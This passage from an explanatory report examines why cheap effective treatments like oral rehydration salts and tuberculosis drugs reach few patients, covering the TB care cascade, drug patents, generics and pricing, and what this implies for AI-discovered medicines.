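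The 12-point difference partly reflects how health workers behaved, as well as how price affected parents. Health workers disliked making sales visits and enjoyed giving things away, so they visited far more homes when the salts were free. But only about 60% of families in the free delivery group received a delivery, which suggests that a better-run programme could do more. The results rely on parents' reports and cover only one month, when parents still remembered the gift clearly.

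A larger trial in Bauchi should show whether the effect lasts, since the plan is to measure use every month for a year (Bonds, 2025, *The impact of pre-emptive home delivery of ORS + zinc*). The campaign ran about eight months late, and its funder approved extra money in November 2025 (GiveWell, 2023, *Clinton Health Access Initiative*). About 76% of people in Bauchi have heard of the salts, more than twice the share of sick children who get them (Innovations for Poverty Action, *The Impact of Home-Based Distribution of Preventive Diarrhea Treatment Kits in Nigeria*). In the neighbouring state of Gombe, the charity New Incentives began handing out salts at vaccination visits in May 2025, which avoids the cost of going door to door.

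Price and knowledge both matter, but in different places. In Uganda, a charge of a few cents kept some families from using the salts. In India, most providers knew about the salts but did not give them, and parents who said they preferred the salts seldom asked for them.

### Which AI-discovered treatments would share the handicap

A treatment resembles oral rehydration salts if patients cannot see it working and nobody earns much by selling it. The trials in India suggest that the first trait is the bigger obstacle to its use, because it leads clinicians to assume that patients want something else. The table gives judgments rather than findings about whether one real drug and four hypothetical ones have each trait.

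| AI-discovered treatment | Would patients soon notice a benefit? | Would sellers earn much? |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Yes, their skin clears | Yes, while the patent lasts |
| A pill that cures malaria in a day | Yes, the fever falls | Probably not |
| A pill that prevents heart attacks | No | Yes at first, but not once generics arrive |
| A drug that stops tuberculosis from developing | No | Probably not |
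| An antibiotic for resistant infections | Yes, if it works | Yes, if sellers can charge more for it than for older antibiotics |

Preventive drugs are most similar to the salts. A patient can't notice that a drug has prevented a heart attack, and a clinician may doubt that someone who feels well wants to take it. *Factors associated with low tuberculosis preventive therapy prescription rates* found that health workers in rural South Africa who thought their patients were uncomfortable telling others about taking preventive tuberculosis drugs were about four times as likely to prescribe them to fewer than half of their patients. The survey cannot show that this belief caused the low prescribing, but the pattern is similar to the one in India.

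A profitable patent could help, because a company would pay to advertise the drug and persuade doctors to prescribe it, but the patent might also make the drug too expensive for most patients. Once cheap generics arrive, the company loses its reason to promote the drug, and a government or charity may have to promote it instead, as BRAC and the makers of ORSaline did for oral rehydration.

AI could also find treatments without this disadvantage. A drug that stopped diarrhoea within hours would be much easier to sell than a drink that only replaces lost fluid, and clinicians would not need convincing that parents wanted it.

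The new antibiotic would probably have the opposite problem and be overused. Clinicians who give antibiotics to 70% of children with simple diarrhoea would hardly hesitate to prescribe a stronger one. It might spread quickly and sell very well, with many of the doses going to children with viruses and helping bacteria become resistant to it.

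## Where tuberculosis patients are lost between falling ill and cure

Treating tuberculosis takes more steps than treating a child's diarrhoea, which mainly requires fluids for a few days. A person with tuberculosis has to suspect that a cough is serious, see a clinician who orders the right test, start treatment, and keep taking pills for months after feeling better. *Understanding barriers to tuberculosis diagnosis and treatment completion in a low-resource setting* points out that effective drugs have existed for almost eight decades. Yet tuberculosis still kills more people than any other single infection. A better drug can help only with the steps after diagnosis.

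### A cheap cure that takes six months

Streptomycin, discovered in 1943, was the first drug that worked well against tuberculosis, but the bacteria often became resistant when patients took it alone. Doctors learned to combine several drugs, at first for 18 months or more. Trials in the 1970s showed that combinations including rifampicin and pyrazinamide could cut this to six months. The standard treatment still uses four drugs from that era. Patients usually take all four for two months, then two of them for four more months. Most people feel better within weeks, but some bacteria survive for months and can cause a relapse if the patient stops treatment early.

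The drugs for a full course cost health programmes tens of dollars, but the staff, clinics and hospital beds cost much more. *Quantifying gaps in the tuberculosis care cascade in Brazil* (Emani, Alves and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the health system spends an average of $1,250 per patient on treatment and $59 on diagnosis. Patients usually get the drugs free but pay for travel and food and lose wages. In 41 national surveys, an average of 47% of affected households faced total costs above 20% of their annual income (Smith, *WHO report*, 2026). Among the 30 countries with the most tuberculosis, the share of people who get social protection to help with these costs ranges from 3.1% in Uganda to 94% in Mongolia (WHO, *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges*, 2025).

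The treatment works well for people who get it. About 90% of those who started treatment for drug-susceptible tuberculosis in 2024 completed it successfully.

### Cases, deaths and money in 2025

WHO's *Global Tuberculosis Report 2026* estimates that 10.6 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2025 and 1.13 million died. Deaths have fallen by 35% since 2015, which meets the goal for 2020 but not the 2025 goal of 75%. New cases per 100,000 people have fallen by 14%, against a goal of 50% (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*).

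Low- and middle-income countries had $6.6 billion for tuberculosis in 2025, 30% of the $22 billion a year that United Nations members want to reach by 2027. Foreign aid fell by 14% to $940 million, and the American government cancelled 79% of its aid agency's awards for tuberculosis services. But affected countries raised their own spending from $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion, so the total rose. CIDRAP's *WHO* reports that WHO's data show no clear harm from the aid cuts so far.

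Health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million new tuberculosis patients in 2025, or 79% of the people who fell ill. The other 2.2 million include people whom nobody diagnosed and people whose doctors treated them without telling the government. About 370,000 people developed tuberculosis that resists rifampicin, the most important of the standard drugs, in 2025, and only 42% of them started treatment for it. Treatment succeeded for about 70% of the people who started it in 2023.

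By multiplying these figures, we can estimate that roughly 71% of patients with ordinary tuberculosis (79% × 90%) and 29% of those with rifampicin-resistant disease (42% × 70%) are found and successfully treated. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, at least for ordinary tuberculosis, because private doctors cure some patients they don't report.

### India's losses step by step

India has about a quarter of the world's tuberculosis cases. The best-known cascade for any country is in *The Tuberculosis Cascade of Care in India's Public Sector* (Subbaraman, Nathavitharana and colleagues, 2016), which combined official data for 2013 with 39 published studies to estimate how many patients completed each step in the government's tuberculosis programme.

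| Step | Patients | Share of all patients | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill with tuberculosis | 2,700,000 | 100% | – |
| Evaluated at a government facility | 1,938,000 | 72% | 72% |
| Diagnosed | 1,630,000 | 60% | 84% |
| Registered for treatment | 1,418,000 | 53% | 87% |
| Completed treatment | 1,222,000 | 45% | 86% |
| Alive and free of tuberculosis a year later | 1,049,000 | 39% | 86% |

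After the first step, the programme kept at least 84% of patients each time, which looks respectable, but only 39% got to the end.

The first step is also the least certain, because the estimated number of patients who never reached a government facility ranges from below zero to almost 2 million. About half of India's patients may use private doctors, and the researchers could not measure how those patients fared. The 39% is therefore only the share of India's patients whom the government programme cured, and the share who recovered was higher.

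Patients were often lost before treatment because of how clinics organized testing. Most clinics used a microscope to look for bacteria in sputum, the mucus a patient coughs up. This missed patients with few bacteria, who then needed a trial of ordinary antibiotics and a chest X-ray, usually over several visits. About 38% of new patients with few bacteria went undiagnosed even though they had reached a clinic that tested for tuberculosis. Newer molecular tests detect many of these cases in a single visit, but in 2025 only 59% of newly diagnosed people worldwide had one as their first test.

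Other patients were diagnosed but never started treatment. Testing centres in India referred people to a treatment centre nearer home, and in three studies that traced these patients, 72% had dropped out during the referral. No drug can help patients who drop out at that point, but a clinic that tests and treats in the same building might.

The weakest step differs between countries. *Assessing the quality of tuberculosis care using routine surveillance data* found that in Mongolia only 63% of people referred by clinics for testing completed it, but 97% of those diagnosed began treatment. In South Africa, 12–25% of diagnosed patients drop out before treatment, and an estimated 17% of those who drop out die, according to *An economic evaluation of the LINKEDin study*. Losses of this size are not inevitable. *Optimizing Quality of Care for Elderly Tuberculosis Patients in Shanghai, China* found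 that 99.9% of older patients diagnosed there started treatment, and 89% of those who started completed it.

### A better drug or an earlier diagnosis?

To compare a better drug with better diagnosis, it helps to reduce the cascade to two numbers. If $s$ is the share of patients who start treatment and $c$ is the share of those who are then cured, the share cured overall is

$$s \times c$$

A drug that cured everyone who started it would raise the result to $s$. Getting every patient onto the existing drugs would raise it to $c$. Such a drug would therefore do more good than full coverage with existing ones only where the share of treated patients whom current drugs don't cure is larger than the share of all patients whom the system doesn't find and treat.

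| Patients | Cured now | With a perfect drug | If everyone started treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuberculosis, worldwide, 2025 | 71% | 79% | 90% |
| Rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis, worldwide, 2025 | 29% | 42% | 70% |
| All tuberculosis, India's public programme, 2013 | 39% | 53% | 74% |
| Multidrug-resistant patients who reached the Indian programme, 2013 | 11% | 32% | 33% |

The Indian rows count patients as cured only if they stayed well for a year, a stricter standard than WHO's. In India, a perfect drug for multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (resistant to both rifampicin and isoniazid) would have tripled the number of cures, because the treatment available in 2013 was long and toxic and often failed. Getting everyone onto treatment would have produced about the same gain. A perfect new drug would add much less for ordinary tuberculosis, which the old drugs treat well.

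These sums leave out time, which matters because tuberculosis can kill before treatment works. Emani and colleagues built a computer model of Brazil's patients in which each one moves month by month between untreated illness, treatment, cure and death. They then removed one problem at a time.

| Problem removed | Fall in tuberculosis deaths |
|---|---|
| Any delay before diagnosis | 63.5% |
| Patients stopping treatment early | 12.7% |
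| Treatment failure | 4.4% |
| Tests that miss the disease | 4.0% |
| Diagnosed patients never starting treatment | 1.5% |

Tuberculosis patients in Brazil go undiagnosed for an average of six months, and most are seriously ill by the time they start treatment. The two-number formula would understate the benefit of earlier diagnosis here, because about 90% of patients do start treatment. More accurate tests alone would prevent few deaths, because most of the delay comes before the patient takes a test.

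The comparison slightly favors removing delays over new drugs. Removing every delay would mean treating people as soon as the disease began, often before they had symptoms, which no health system can do. The 4.4% figure is for a drug that never fails, but about 60% of the deaths in the model happened during treatment, so a drug that rescued people who arrive very ill could save more lives. Removing delay cut the years of healthy life lost by 71% for all patients but only 26% for those with rifampicin-resistant disease, who often did badly even when treatment began promptly.

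A drug can do less in poorer countries. *Importance of confirmatory test characteristics in optimizing community-based screening for tuberculosis* modelled a setting similar to Uganda, where 42% of adults with tuberculosis would get treatment through ordinary care and 90% of those treated would eventually be cured. In the model, 71% of deaths occurred before treatment, so most would still occur even if a drug saved everyone who took it.

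### When the patient does see a doctor

Part of the delay occurs before patients seek care. In surveys of Indian communities that Subbaraman and colleagues pooled, 39% of people who had been coughing for more than two weeks had not seen any medical provider. But many patients who do seek care see several doctors before one suspects tuberculosis.

Researchers have studied this by sending actors to practitioners as standardized patients. *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care* (Das, Kwan and colleagues, 2015), a pilot in Delhi, was the first such study of tuberculosis. It found a wide know-do gap. Doctors with a medical degree had about 2.4 times other practitioners' odds of managing a case correctly.

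A much larger study followed in Mumbai and in Patna, the capital of Bihar. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2018), in *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, sent 24 actors on about 2,600 visits to 1,203 private health facilities. The actors played four patients:

- someone with two to three weeks of cough and fever
- the same patient after a week of antibiotics that did not help, carrying an abnormal chest X-ray
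- someone carrying a laboratory report that confirmed tuberculosis
- someone whose cough had returned after incomplete treatment, which suggests drug resistance

The standard for correct management was lenient. For the first patient, a clinician could meet it by ordering a chest X-ray or sputum test, or by referring the patient elsewhere. Even so, clinicians managed only 35% of visits correctly in results weighted to represent the two cities. They gave unnecessary medicines to nearly all the actors.

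When clinicians saw the same case again on another day, they repeated what they had done before, including mistakes, about 75% of the time. This suggests that the errors are mostly habits and that a patient who returns to the same doctor will often get the same wrong treatment. Kwan and colleagues cite earlier research in which Indian patients saw an average of three providers before diagnosis.

Whether public clinics do better than private ones depends on the standard used to judge them. *Tuberculosis diagnosis and management in the public versus private sector* found that public facilities in Mumbai managed 75% of visits correctly and private ones 35%, judged by national guidelines that favour testing sputum. When the researchers accepted an X-ray for the simple case but required a test for drug resistance in the other case, private facilities managed 67% of visits correctly and public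 ones 51%.

The actors could make only one visit, and some doctors may order tests when a patient returns still coughing. But waiting for a return visit adds another delay. A new tuberculosis drug would have made no difference to most of these visits because the clinician never reached the point of choosing a tuberculosis drug.

### Six months instead of two years

Better drugs had the most to offer patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis, and the disease provides a recent test of how fast a better treatment can spread. Treatment used to last up to 24 months and included painful injections and drugs with toxic side effects. In 2022 WHO recommended BPaLM, a six-month, all-pill combination of bedaquiline, pretomanid, linezolid and moxifloxacin.

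The share of people treated for rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis who received a six-month regimen rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. Few treatments spread that quickly. It helped that the new regimen replaced a much worse one for patients whom clinics were already treating, that it saved those clinics work, and that the price of bedaquiline fell after disputes over its patents.

But these are shares of the people treated, and only 42% of the people who developed rifampicin-resistant disease started any treatment in 2025. Of those, 42% got a six-month regimen, so the new drugs reached about 18% of everyone who developed the disease, six years after regulators first approved pretomanid, the newest drug in the combination. Without better diagnosis, BPaLM's coverage cannot rise above 42%, even if every clinic adopts it.

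Its effect on cures is not yet clear, because the 70% success rate is for people who started treatment in 2023, when few of them received it. If success rose to 90%, as for ordinary tuberculosis, the share of all rifampicin-resistant patients cured would rise from 29% to 38%. If success stayed at 70% but 79% of patients started treatment, matching the share of people with ordinary tuberculosis who are diagnosed, the share cured would rise to 55%.

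Ordinary tuberculosis may soon have shorter treatments too. Treatment Action Group's *Research Round Up* reports that in two trials presented in November 2026, four-month treatments worked as well as the standard six-month treatment, but shorter regimens in a third trial were less effective and less safe. If a four-month course had halved India's losses during treatment in 2013, the share of patients cured would have risen from 39% to 42%.

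### What treatment has achieved

The existing drugs work, though counting the patients who drop out can make them look like a failure. *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降* (王, Xinhua, 2026) reports WHO's estimate that timely treatment has saved about 86 million lives since 2000, or more than 3 million a year on average. Compared with 1.13 million deaths in 2025, that average suggests that treatment now prevents very roughly three quarters of the deaths that would otherwise occur.

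This is much better than India's 39%, partly because a cascade for one programme in one year counts people as missed even if they get treatment later or from a private doctor. The higher estimate also depends on assumptions about how many people would have died without treatment. But if it is even roughly right, a drug can achieve well over 50% of its potential benefit even when many patients are lost before cure. However, tuberculosis drugs had decades to reach that level, since the count of lives saved starts more than half a century after streptomycin was introduced.

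Some places have also made fast progress with mostly old drugs. Since 2015, tuberculosis deaths have halved in WHO's African and European regions and fallen by more than a third in India and China, according to CIDRAP. Wider HIV treatment explains part of the decline in Africa, because HIV makes tuberculosis far more deadly. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund, a large donor to tuberculosis programmes, sees such gains as evidence that countries already know what works and need to do more of it. Sands (2025), in *Global TB Report*, counts shorter treatments and AI that reads chest X-rays among the tools that work, so his argument for better delivery relies partly on new inventions.

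### What a vaccine would change

A vaccine could avoid most of the cascade, since people who never fall ill don't need diagnosis or treatment and don't infect anyone else. The existing vaccine, BCG, is about a century old. It protects small children against the worst forms of tuberculosis but does little for adults, who spread most of the disease.

The most advanced vaccine candidate for adults, M72/AS01E, roughly halved the number of people who fell ill over three years in a mid-stage trial, and a much larger trial is under way. Treatment Action Group reports that, in the earlier trial, people with more of one type of antibody after vaccination were less likely to develop tuberculosis. If other studies confirm this, researchers could use a blood test to screen new vaccines, including AI-designed ones, before waiting years to see who falls ill. BioNTech's mRNA vaccines against tuberculosis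 have produced lasting immune responses in early trials, but nobody knows yet whether they prevent the disease.

Delivery would still limit the benefit. Adults have no routine vaccination visits, and COVID-19 vaccines reached only about a third of people in low-income countries. If a vaccine that halves the risk reached a third of the people who would otherwise fall ill, it would prevent about 17% of cases, or 1.8 million a year at current case numbers. That is slightly more than the 14% fall in the rate of new cases between 2015 and 2025, and the gain would grow as fewer people passed on the infection.

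Preventing each case would also take many injections. At the worldwide rate of 129 new cases per 100,000 people a year, giving such a vaccine to 100,000 people would prevent about 65 cases a year. Health services could prevent more cases with the same number of injections by vaccinating people at high risk, such as those who live with a patient, but they would have to find them first. Pills that prevent tuberculosis already exist, and in 2025 they reached 26% of people living with a newly diagnosed patient.

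## Patents and prices

The six-month treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis spread quickly partly because one of its drugs, bedaquiline, had become much cheaper. AI-discovered drugs will usually be under patent when they go on sale, and many will cost far more to buy than to make. What poor countries pay will depend on patent law, deals between drug companies and generic makers, and whether donors help.

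### What determines the price in a poor country

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time. Each country grants its own patents, so a company can hold a patent on a drug in Brazil but not in Malawi. While the patent lasts, the company can charge whatever price earns it the most. Once several generic makers compete, the price usually falls close to the cost of production.

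Until the 1990s many developing countries did not allow patents on medicines. India allowed them only on manufacturing processes, so an Indian firm could legally copy a new drug if it found another way to make it. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, took effect in 1995 and requires member countries to grant patents on medicines that last at least 20 years from the application. India began granting patents on medicines themselves in 2005. The least developed countries need not enforce patents on medicines until 2033, but the exemption helps them little if the countries that could supply the drugs have granted patents.

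TRIPS also lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows another firm to make a patented drug without the patent holder's consent, normally for a fee. Brazil did this in 2007 with the HIV drug efavirenz. Merck was charging $1.59 a pill, while Indian firms charged about $0.45. Compulsory licences are harder to use for countries that have no drug factories, because they must import the drug, and exporting under a compulsory licence requires a cumbersome special procedure. For many years, the only use of that procedure was a Canadian firm's shipment of HIV drugs to Rwanda.

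A voluntary licence avoids the legal fight. The patent holder may share its technical knowledge, but it also chooses which countries can buy the generics. A company can instead keep all the sales and charge poorer countries less, which economists call tiered pricing. Johnson & Johnson at first charged about $30,000 for a course of bedaquiline in rich countries, $3,000 in middle-income ones and $900 in the poorest.

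Companies often leave middle-income countries out of licences and charge them higher prices because they see a chance of profit there, even though many patients in these countries are poor.

### Four drugs that became cheap

The price of every drug in this table has fallen enormously. The low prices are approximate and are available only to countries that can buy from generic makers or through international programmes.

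| Drug | Early US price | Later low price | Time from first approval to cheap generics | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV combination therapy | Over $10,000 a year | Under $45 a year | About 5 years | 77% of people with HIV in 2024 |
| Sofosbuvir, for hepatitis C | $84,000 a course | Under $100 a course | A few years | About 20% of people with hepatitis C by 2022 |
| Bedaquiline, for resistant tuberculosis | $30,000 a course | $130 a course | Nearly 11 years | About 18% of people who fell ill in 2025, in six-month regimens |
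| Lenacapavir, to prevent HIV | $28,000 a year | $40 a year | 16 months | More than 125,000 people in Africa by November 2026 |

Price alone cannot explain the differences in the last column. A hepatitis C cure costs little more than two years of HIV drugs, yet it has reached a much smaller share of patients.

### HIV: a price cut and the money to use it

From 1996, combinations of three drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one in rich countries. Hardly anyone in Africa could afford them. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350 a year. Cipla could do this because India did not yet grant patents on medicines. By 2003 competition had cut the lowest prices to about $140.

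Activists made it politically possible to buy these copies. Thirty-nine drug companies had sued South Africa's government over a law that would have let it import cheaper medicines. Protests led by the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' group, embarrassed the companies, and they dropped the case in April 2001. That November, trade ministers meeting in Doha declared that TRIPS should not stop countries from protecting public health.

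The cheap drugs still reached few people at first. At the end of 2002, only about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment, out of several million who needed it. The number treated rose quickly after donors created the Global Fund in 2002 and the United States launched PEPFAR, its own HIV programme, in 2003 with a promise of $15 billion over five years. The low price meant this money could treat far more people. If all of it had gone on drugs, the $3 billion a year would have treated 300,000 people at $10,000 each or more than 8 million at $350.

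About a quarter of people with HIV were on treatment by 2010 and nearly half by 2015. The guidelines in 2010 recommended the drugs only for people with more advanced infections, and coverage of that group was already close to half, nine years after Cipla's offer. This is one of the best precedents for Amodei's forecast, although Cipla made its offer five years after the treatment became available in rich countries.

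### Hepatitis C: a cheap cure with few takers

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly damages the liver. Sofosbuvir, combined with another drug, cures more than nine in ten patients with about 12 weeks of pills. Gilead, an American company, won US approval for it in December 2013. Within a year it had licensed Indian firms to sell generics in 91 countries, so poor countries did not have to wait for the patent to expire.

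WHO estimated that about 50 million people had hepatitis C in 2022. Health services had diagnosed about 36% of them and treated about 20%. Most of the untreated people had not been diagnosed, partly because people can carry the virus for decades without symptoms and partly because hepatitis C had no equivalent of PEPFAR to pay for testing.

In Egypt, which had one of the highest infection rates in the world, the government looked for patients to treat with the same pills. Local companies made generics, and the price of a course fell from $900 in 2014 to about $45. In 2018 and 2019 the government tested about 50 million people in seven months and offered free treatment to those infected. More than 4 million Egyptians have now received treatment. The low price made such a campaign affordable, but other countries had access to similar prices and did not run one.

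### Bedaquiline: the second patent

American regulators approved bedaquiline in December 2012. Johnson & Johnson's main patent expired in July 2023, but the company had also sought patents on a salt of the drug, which could have kept generics out of many countries until 2027. Critics call this practice "evergreening". Two tuberculosis survivors, Nandita Venkatesan and Phumeza Tisile, opposed the application in India, and the Indian patent office rejected it in March 2023.

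In July the novelist John Green urged his large online audience to put pressure on Johnson & Johnson. Within days, the company and the Global Drug Facility, which buys tuberculosis drugs for many countries, announced a deal allowing the facility to supply generics. The two had already been negotiating, so it is hard to know how much the campaign achieved. By the end of August Johnson & Johnson had cut its price from $289 to $130 a course, below the $194 the Indian firm Lupin was asking for its generic. In September it said it would not enforce the later patents in 134 low- and middle-income countries.

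Price only partly explains bedaquiline's slow start. Doctors were cautious because the first approval rested on small trials, and the drug became much more useful once the six-month treatment arrived. A lower price also does not help the majority of patients, who never start treatment.

### Lenacapavir: a licence before approval

Lenacapavir, also from Gilead, is a twice-yearly injection that almost completely prevents HIV infection. In *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir*, Cullinan (2026) reports that Gilead licensed the drug royalty-free to six generic makers in October 2024, eight months before the FDA approved it for prevention. One of the six, Dr. Reddy's of India, developed its version with help from donors, and the FDA cleared it 16 months after Gilead's.

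Zambia launched Gilead's branded lenacapavir on 1 December 2025, less than six months after the American approval, and few drugs have reached a poor country so soon. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) reports that Zambia received the world's first delivery of the generic a year later, with a shipment to Uganda due within days and one to Zimbabwe in early 2027.

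More than 125,000 people in Africa had started lenacapavir by early November 2026. *Lenacapavir, the revolutionary HIV drug, still hasn’t reached Latin America* (Royo Gual, 2026) reports that a Gilead vice president expected 600,000 users by the end of the year, and that the Global Fund had raised its target from two million people to three million. The African total is about 4% of that target. Supply has been one of the limits. Unitaid, one of the agencies that backed the generic, says in *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) that demand has far exceeded what Gilead can provide.

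A shortage of tablets could slow the generics too. People starting lenacapavir take four tablets over the first two days so that the drug quickly reaches a protective level. *Lenacapavir* (2026), by the campaign Make Medicines Affordable, warns that generic makers have little interest in a tablet that each customer needs only once. One maker told the campaign that it did not plan to produce the tablets, and another was months away from seeking approval. Gilead could supply them itself, but it told the campaign that supplying generic versions was now its licensees' job.

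The licence covers 120 countries but leaves out much of Latin America, including Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, where volunteers took part in the trials. Gilead (2026) announced a deal in September to supply the region through the Pan American Health Organization. Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) objects that the announcement gave no price, quantities or delivery dates. In a statement carried by allAfrica (2026), MSF called for lenacapavir to cost no more than $40 a year in every low- and middle-income country and urged Brazil to consider a compulsory licence if Gilead refuses.

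Brazil has a large public HIV programme and its own drug industry, so it could probably deliver lenacapavir better than many of the countries the licence covers. The obstacle in Brazil is price, which shows that delivery is not always the hard part.

### Do patents delay drugs or bring them sooner?

Patents look like an obstacle in these cases, which all involve drugs that donors or campaigners cared about. Most drugs have no such backers, and someone has to pay to register them, find distributors and tell doctors about them. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2016) tracks the launch of 642 new drugs in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. A quarter of the drugs had launched within two years in the average high-income country, but this took nine years in the average low-income country.

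Their explanation is that a company launches a drug in a country only if it expects to recover the cost of doing so. In a simplified form of their model, that requires

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \beta^k \pi \ge \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the one-off cost of launching, $\pi$ is the yearly profit while the patent lasts, $T$ is the length of the patent, $t$ is the number of years already gone, and $\beta$ is slightly below 1 because later profits are worth less. Suppose launching costs $2 million and would earn $300,000 a year. With ten years of patent left, the company makes about $3 million and goes ahead. With five years left it makes about $1.5 million, so it stays away. A generic firm may not step in either, since it faces most of the same costs and has to share the market with other generic firms.

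The data fit this account. After adjusting for income, population and other differences, Cockburn and colleagues estimate that long patents on drugs shorten launch lags by about 55%, compared with no such patents. At that rate, the nine-year wait above would fall to about four years. Short patents made no difference, which is expected because about ten years usually pass between the patent application and the drug's approval. Strict price controls lengthened lags by about 25%, or by more than 80% when the researchers tried to correct for countries choosing their own policies. The main results held when they left out high-income countries.

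However, the study counts a drug as launched when it first appears for sale, even if only a few people can buy it. Drugs launched sooner in countries with more unequal incomes, and the researchers suggest this is probably because those countries have a wealthy elite who can afford them. Patents could therefore bring a drug to private hospitals in the capital years earlier without improving access at village clinics.

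The opposing case starts with Cipla, because India's weak patent law helped millions of HIV patients in Africa. Cockburn and colleagues could not capture this benefit because they measured how each country's rules affected drug launches in that country. Patents in poor countries also do little to encourage research, since companies make most of their money elsewhere. The exception is research on diseases that mainly affect the poor, for which those countries are the only market.

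Researchers also dispute how much patents raise prices. *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries* (Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal, 2016) estimated the effect in India from differences in when the patent office ruled on each drug after the 2005 reform. It found that a patent raised a drug's price by only 3–6% on average and had little effect on the quantity sold. But the increase was larger for newer drugs and for those that had a single maker when the reform began. An AI-discovered drug would be new and, at first, made by one company, so a patent would probably raise its price by more than the average. India's government can also cap prices, which may have held the increases down.

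Weaker patents seem most useful where a donor or government is ready to buy and generic firms are ready to produce, as with HIV. Patents may do more good where a company has to create the market itself, as is usual for heart or cancer drugs in poor countries. Gilead's early licence for lenacapavir avoided much of this conflict in the countries it covered, because donors paid for the launch and generic makers did not have to wait for the patent to expire.

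### Semaglutide after the patent

Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, is a test of what generics do with little help from donors. Its main patents expired in India, China and Brazil in March 2026. The market changed first in India, where *No longer just for the rich* (Mohan, 2026) counted at least 35 generic versions by June, each costing less than 3,000 rupees (about $30) a month. Novo Nordisk, which makes the original, was already charging Indians about a tenth of the American price, and it cut its prices again.

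Monthly semaglutide sales rose from 114,000 units in February to about 434,000 in September, when generics made up 74% of the total, according to Business Standard's *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry* (2026). Total spending rose much less, so the average price per unit fell by about 38%. More than half of the rise in unit sales had come by April. Sales grew by 88% in April, the first full month after the patent expired, then by 12% in May and 4% in June.

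By then unsold stock was building up in warehouses and pharmacies, according to Business Today's *Waistlines expand but drug stocks pile up* (2026). Business Today's *Why is India’s obesity drug market thinning despite the GLP 1 rush?* (2026) reported that companies were struggling to find new patients and keep existing ones on treatment. Growth picked up again in July, so the boom had not ended.

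Even if each unit sold in September was a month's treatment for a different person, the drug reached about 0.24% of the more than 180 million Indians who are overweight or obese. Many of them do not need it, but many people with diabetes do. Mohan describes a mechanic in Mangaluru who pays 3,360 rupees a month, a tenth of his income, for a generic. He calls it affordable, but he has to keep paying for as long as he takes the drug, and many Indians earn much less. According to Free Press Journal's *Mounjaro Becomes India’s Top-Selling GLP-1 Drug*, Eli Lilly's patented Mounjaro is still the best-selling drug of this type by value, which suggests that richer patients still account for much of the market.

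*Why generic obesity drugs are unlikely to help those who need them* (Verma, 2026) blames drug companies for making access difficult in poorer countries even when medicines get cheaper. But in India, at least, the companies have competed hard on price. The remaining obstacles there look more like those for hepatitis C, since patients need a doctor to prescribe the drug and somebody to pay for it every month.

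Semaglutide should also be an easy case, because patients can see it working and sellers profit from it, neither of which is true of oral rehydration salts. Generics nearly quadrupled its use in seven months, but from a very low base. The same price cut would probably increase the use of a preventive heart pill by less.

### Would cheaper discovery mean cheaper drugs?

If AI cut the cost of drug research, prices would not necessarily fall. By the time a drug goes on sale, the company has already spent the research money, and the most profitable price depends on what buyers will pay and what competitors charge. Drug companies often defend high prices by pointing to the cost of research, but when Olivier Wouters and colleagues compared research spending with American prices for 60 new drugs, they found no link between the two.

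Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill that may become the first approved AI-discovered drug, illustrates this. In 2023 the Japanese company Takeda paid Nimbus $4 billion for it and agreed to pay up to $2 billion more if it sells well. Takeda based the price on expected sales, so it would have had no reason to offer less if Nimbus had found the molecule faster.

AI may also cut research costs by less than people expect. In a widely cited estimate, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues put the average cost of each approved drug at $2.6 billion, including failures and the cost of tying up money for years, though critics consider this figure too high. About $1.1 billion of it comes from the stage before human trials, so making that stage free would reduce the total by a little over 40%. Larger savings would require faster trials or fewer failures.

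Cheaper discovery could still lower prices indirectly by producing rival drugs. Gilead's average discount on its hepatitis C drugs in the United States rose from about 22% to about 46% after AbbVie launched a competing drug. If AI lets five companies find good drugs for the same target, none of them can charge as much as a single seller would. Lower costs could also let charities and governments develop drugs themselves and sell them at the cost of production, as the funders of the meningitis A vaccine did.

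A patent lasts 20 years from the application, so developing a drug faster gives the company more years to sell it without competition. Suppose a company applies for a patent in 2028. If development takes ten years, it sells the drug without competition from 2038 until 2048. If AI cuts development to three years, that period starts in 2031. Patients who can pay get the drug seven years sooner, but those who have to wait for the patent to expire still get it in 2048.

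Patents filed after powerful AI arrives will outlast the decade covered by Amodei's forecast, so the cheap generics that eventually follow most drugs will come too late to count towards it. Within the decade, poor countries would have to rely on licences, tiered prices, donations or governments willing to override patents.

### Can anyone patent a drug that an AI invented?

Patents might be weaker for AI-discovered drugs, because most countries require an inventor to be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor in patent applications around the world. An American appeals court rejected his argument in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court did so in 2023. South Africa, whose patent office does not examine applications in depth, granted him a patent.

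Under these rulings, people can still patent inventions they made with AI's help. The US patent office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person must still have conceived the invention, which in American law means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in their own mind. A chemist who uses AI to suggest a thousand molecules, then chooses and modifies one, probably qualifies as an inventor, but someone who asks an AI for a cure for malaria and receives a finished molecule may not.

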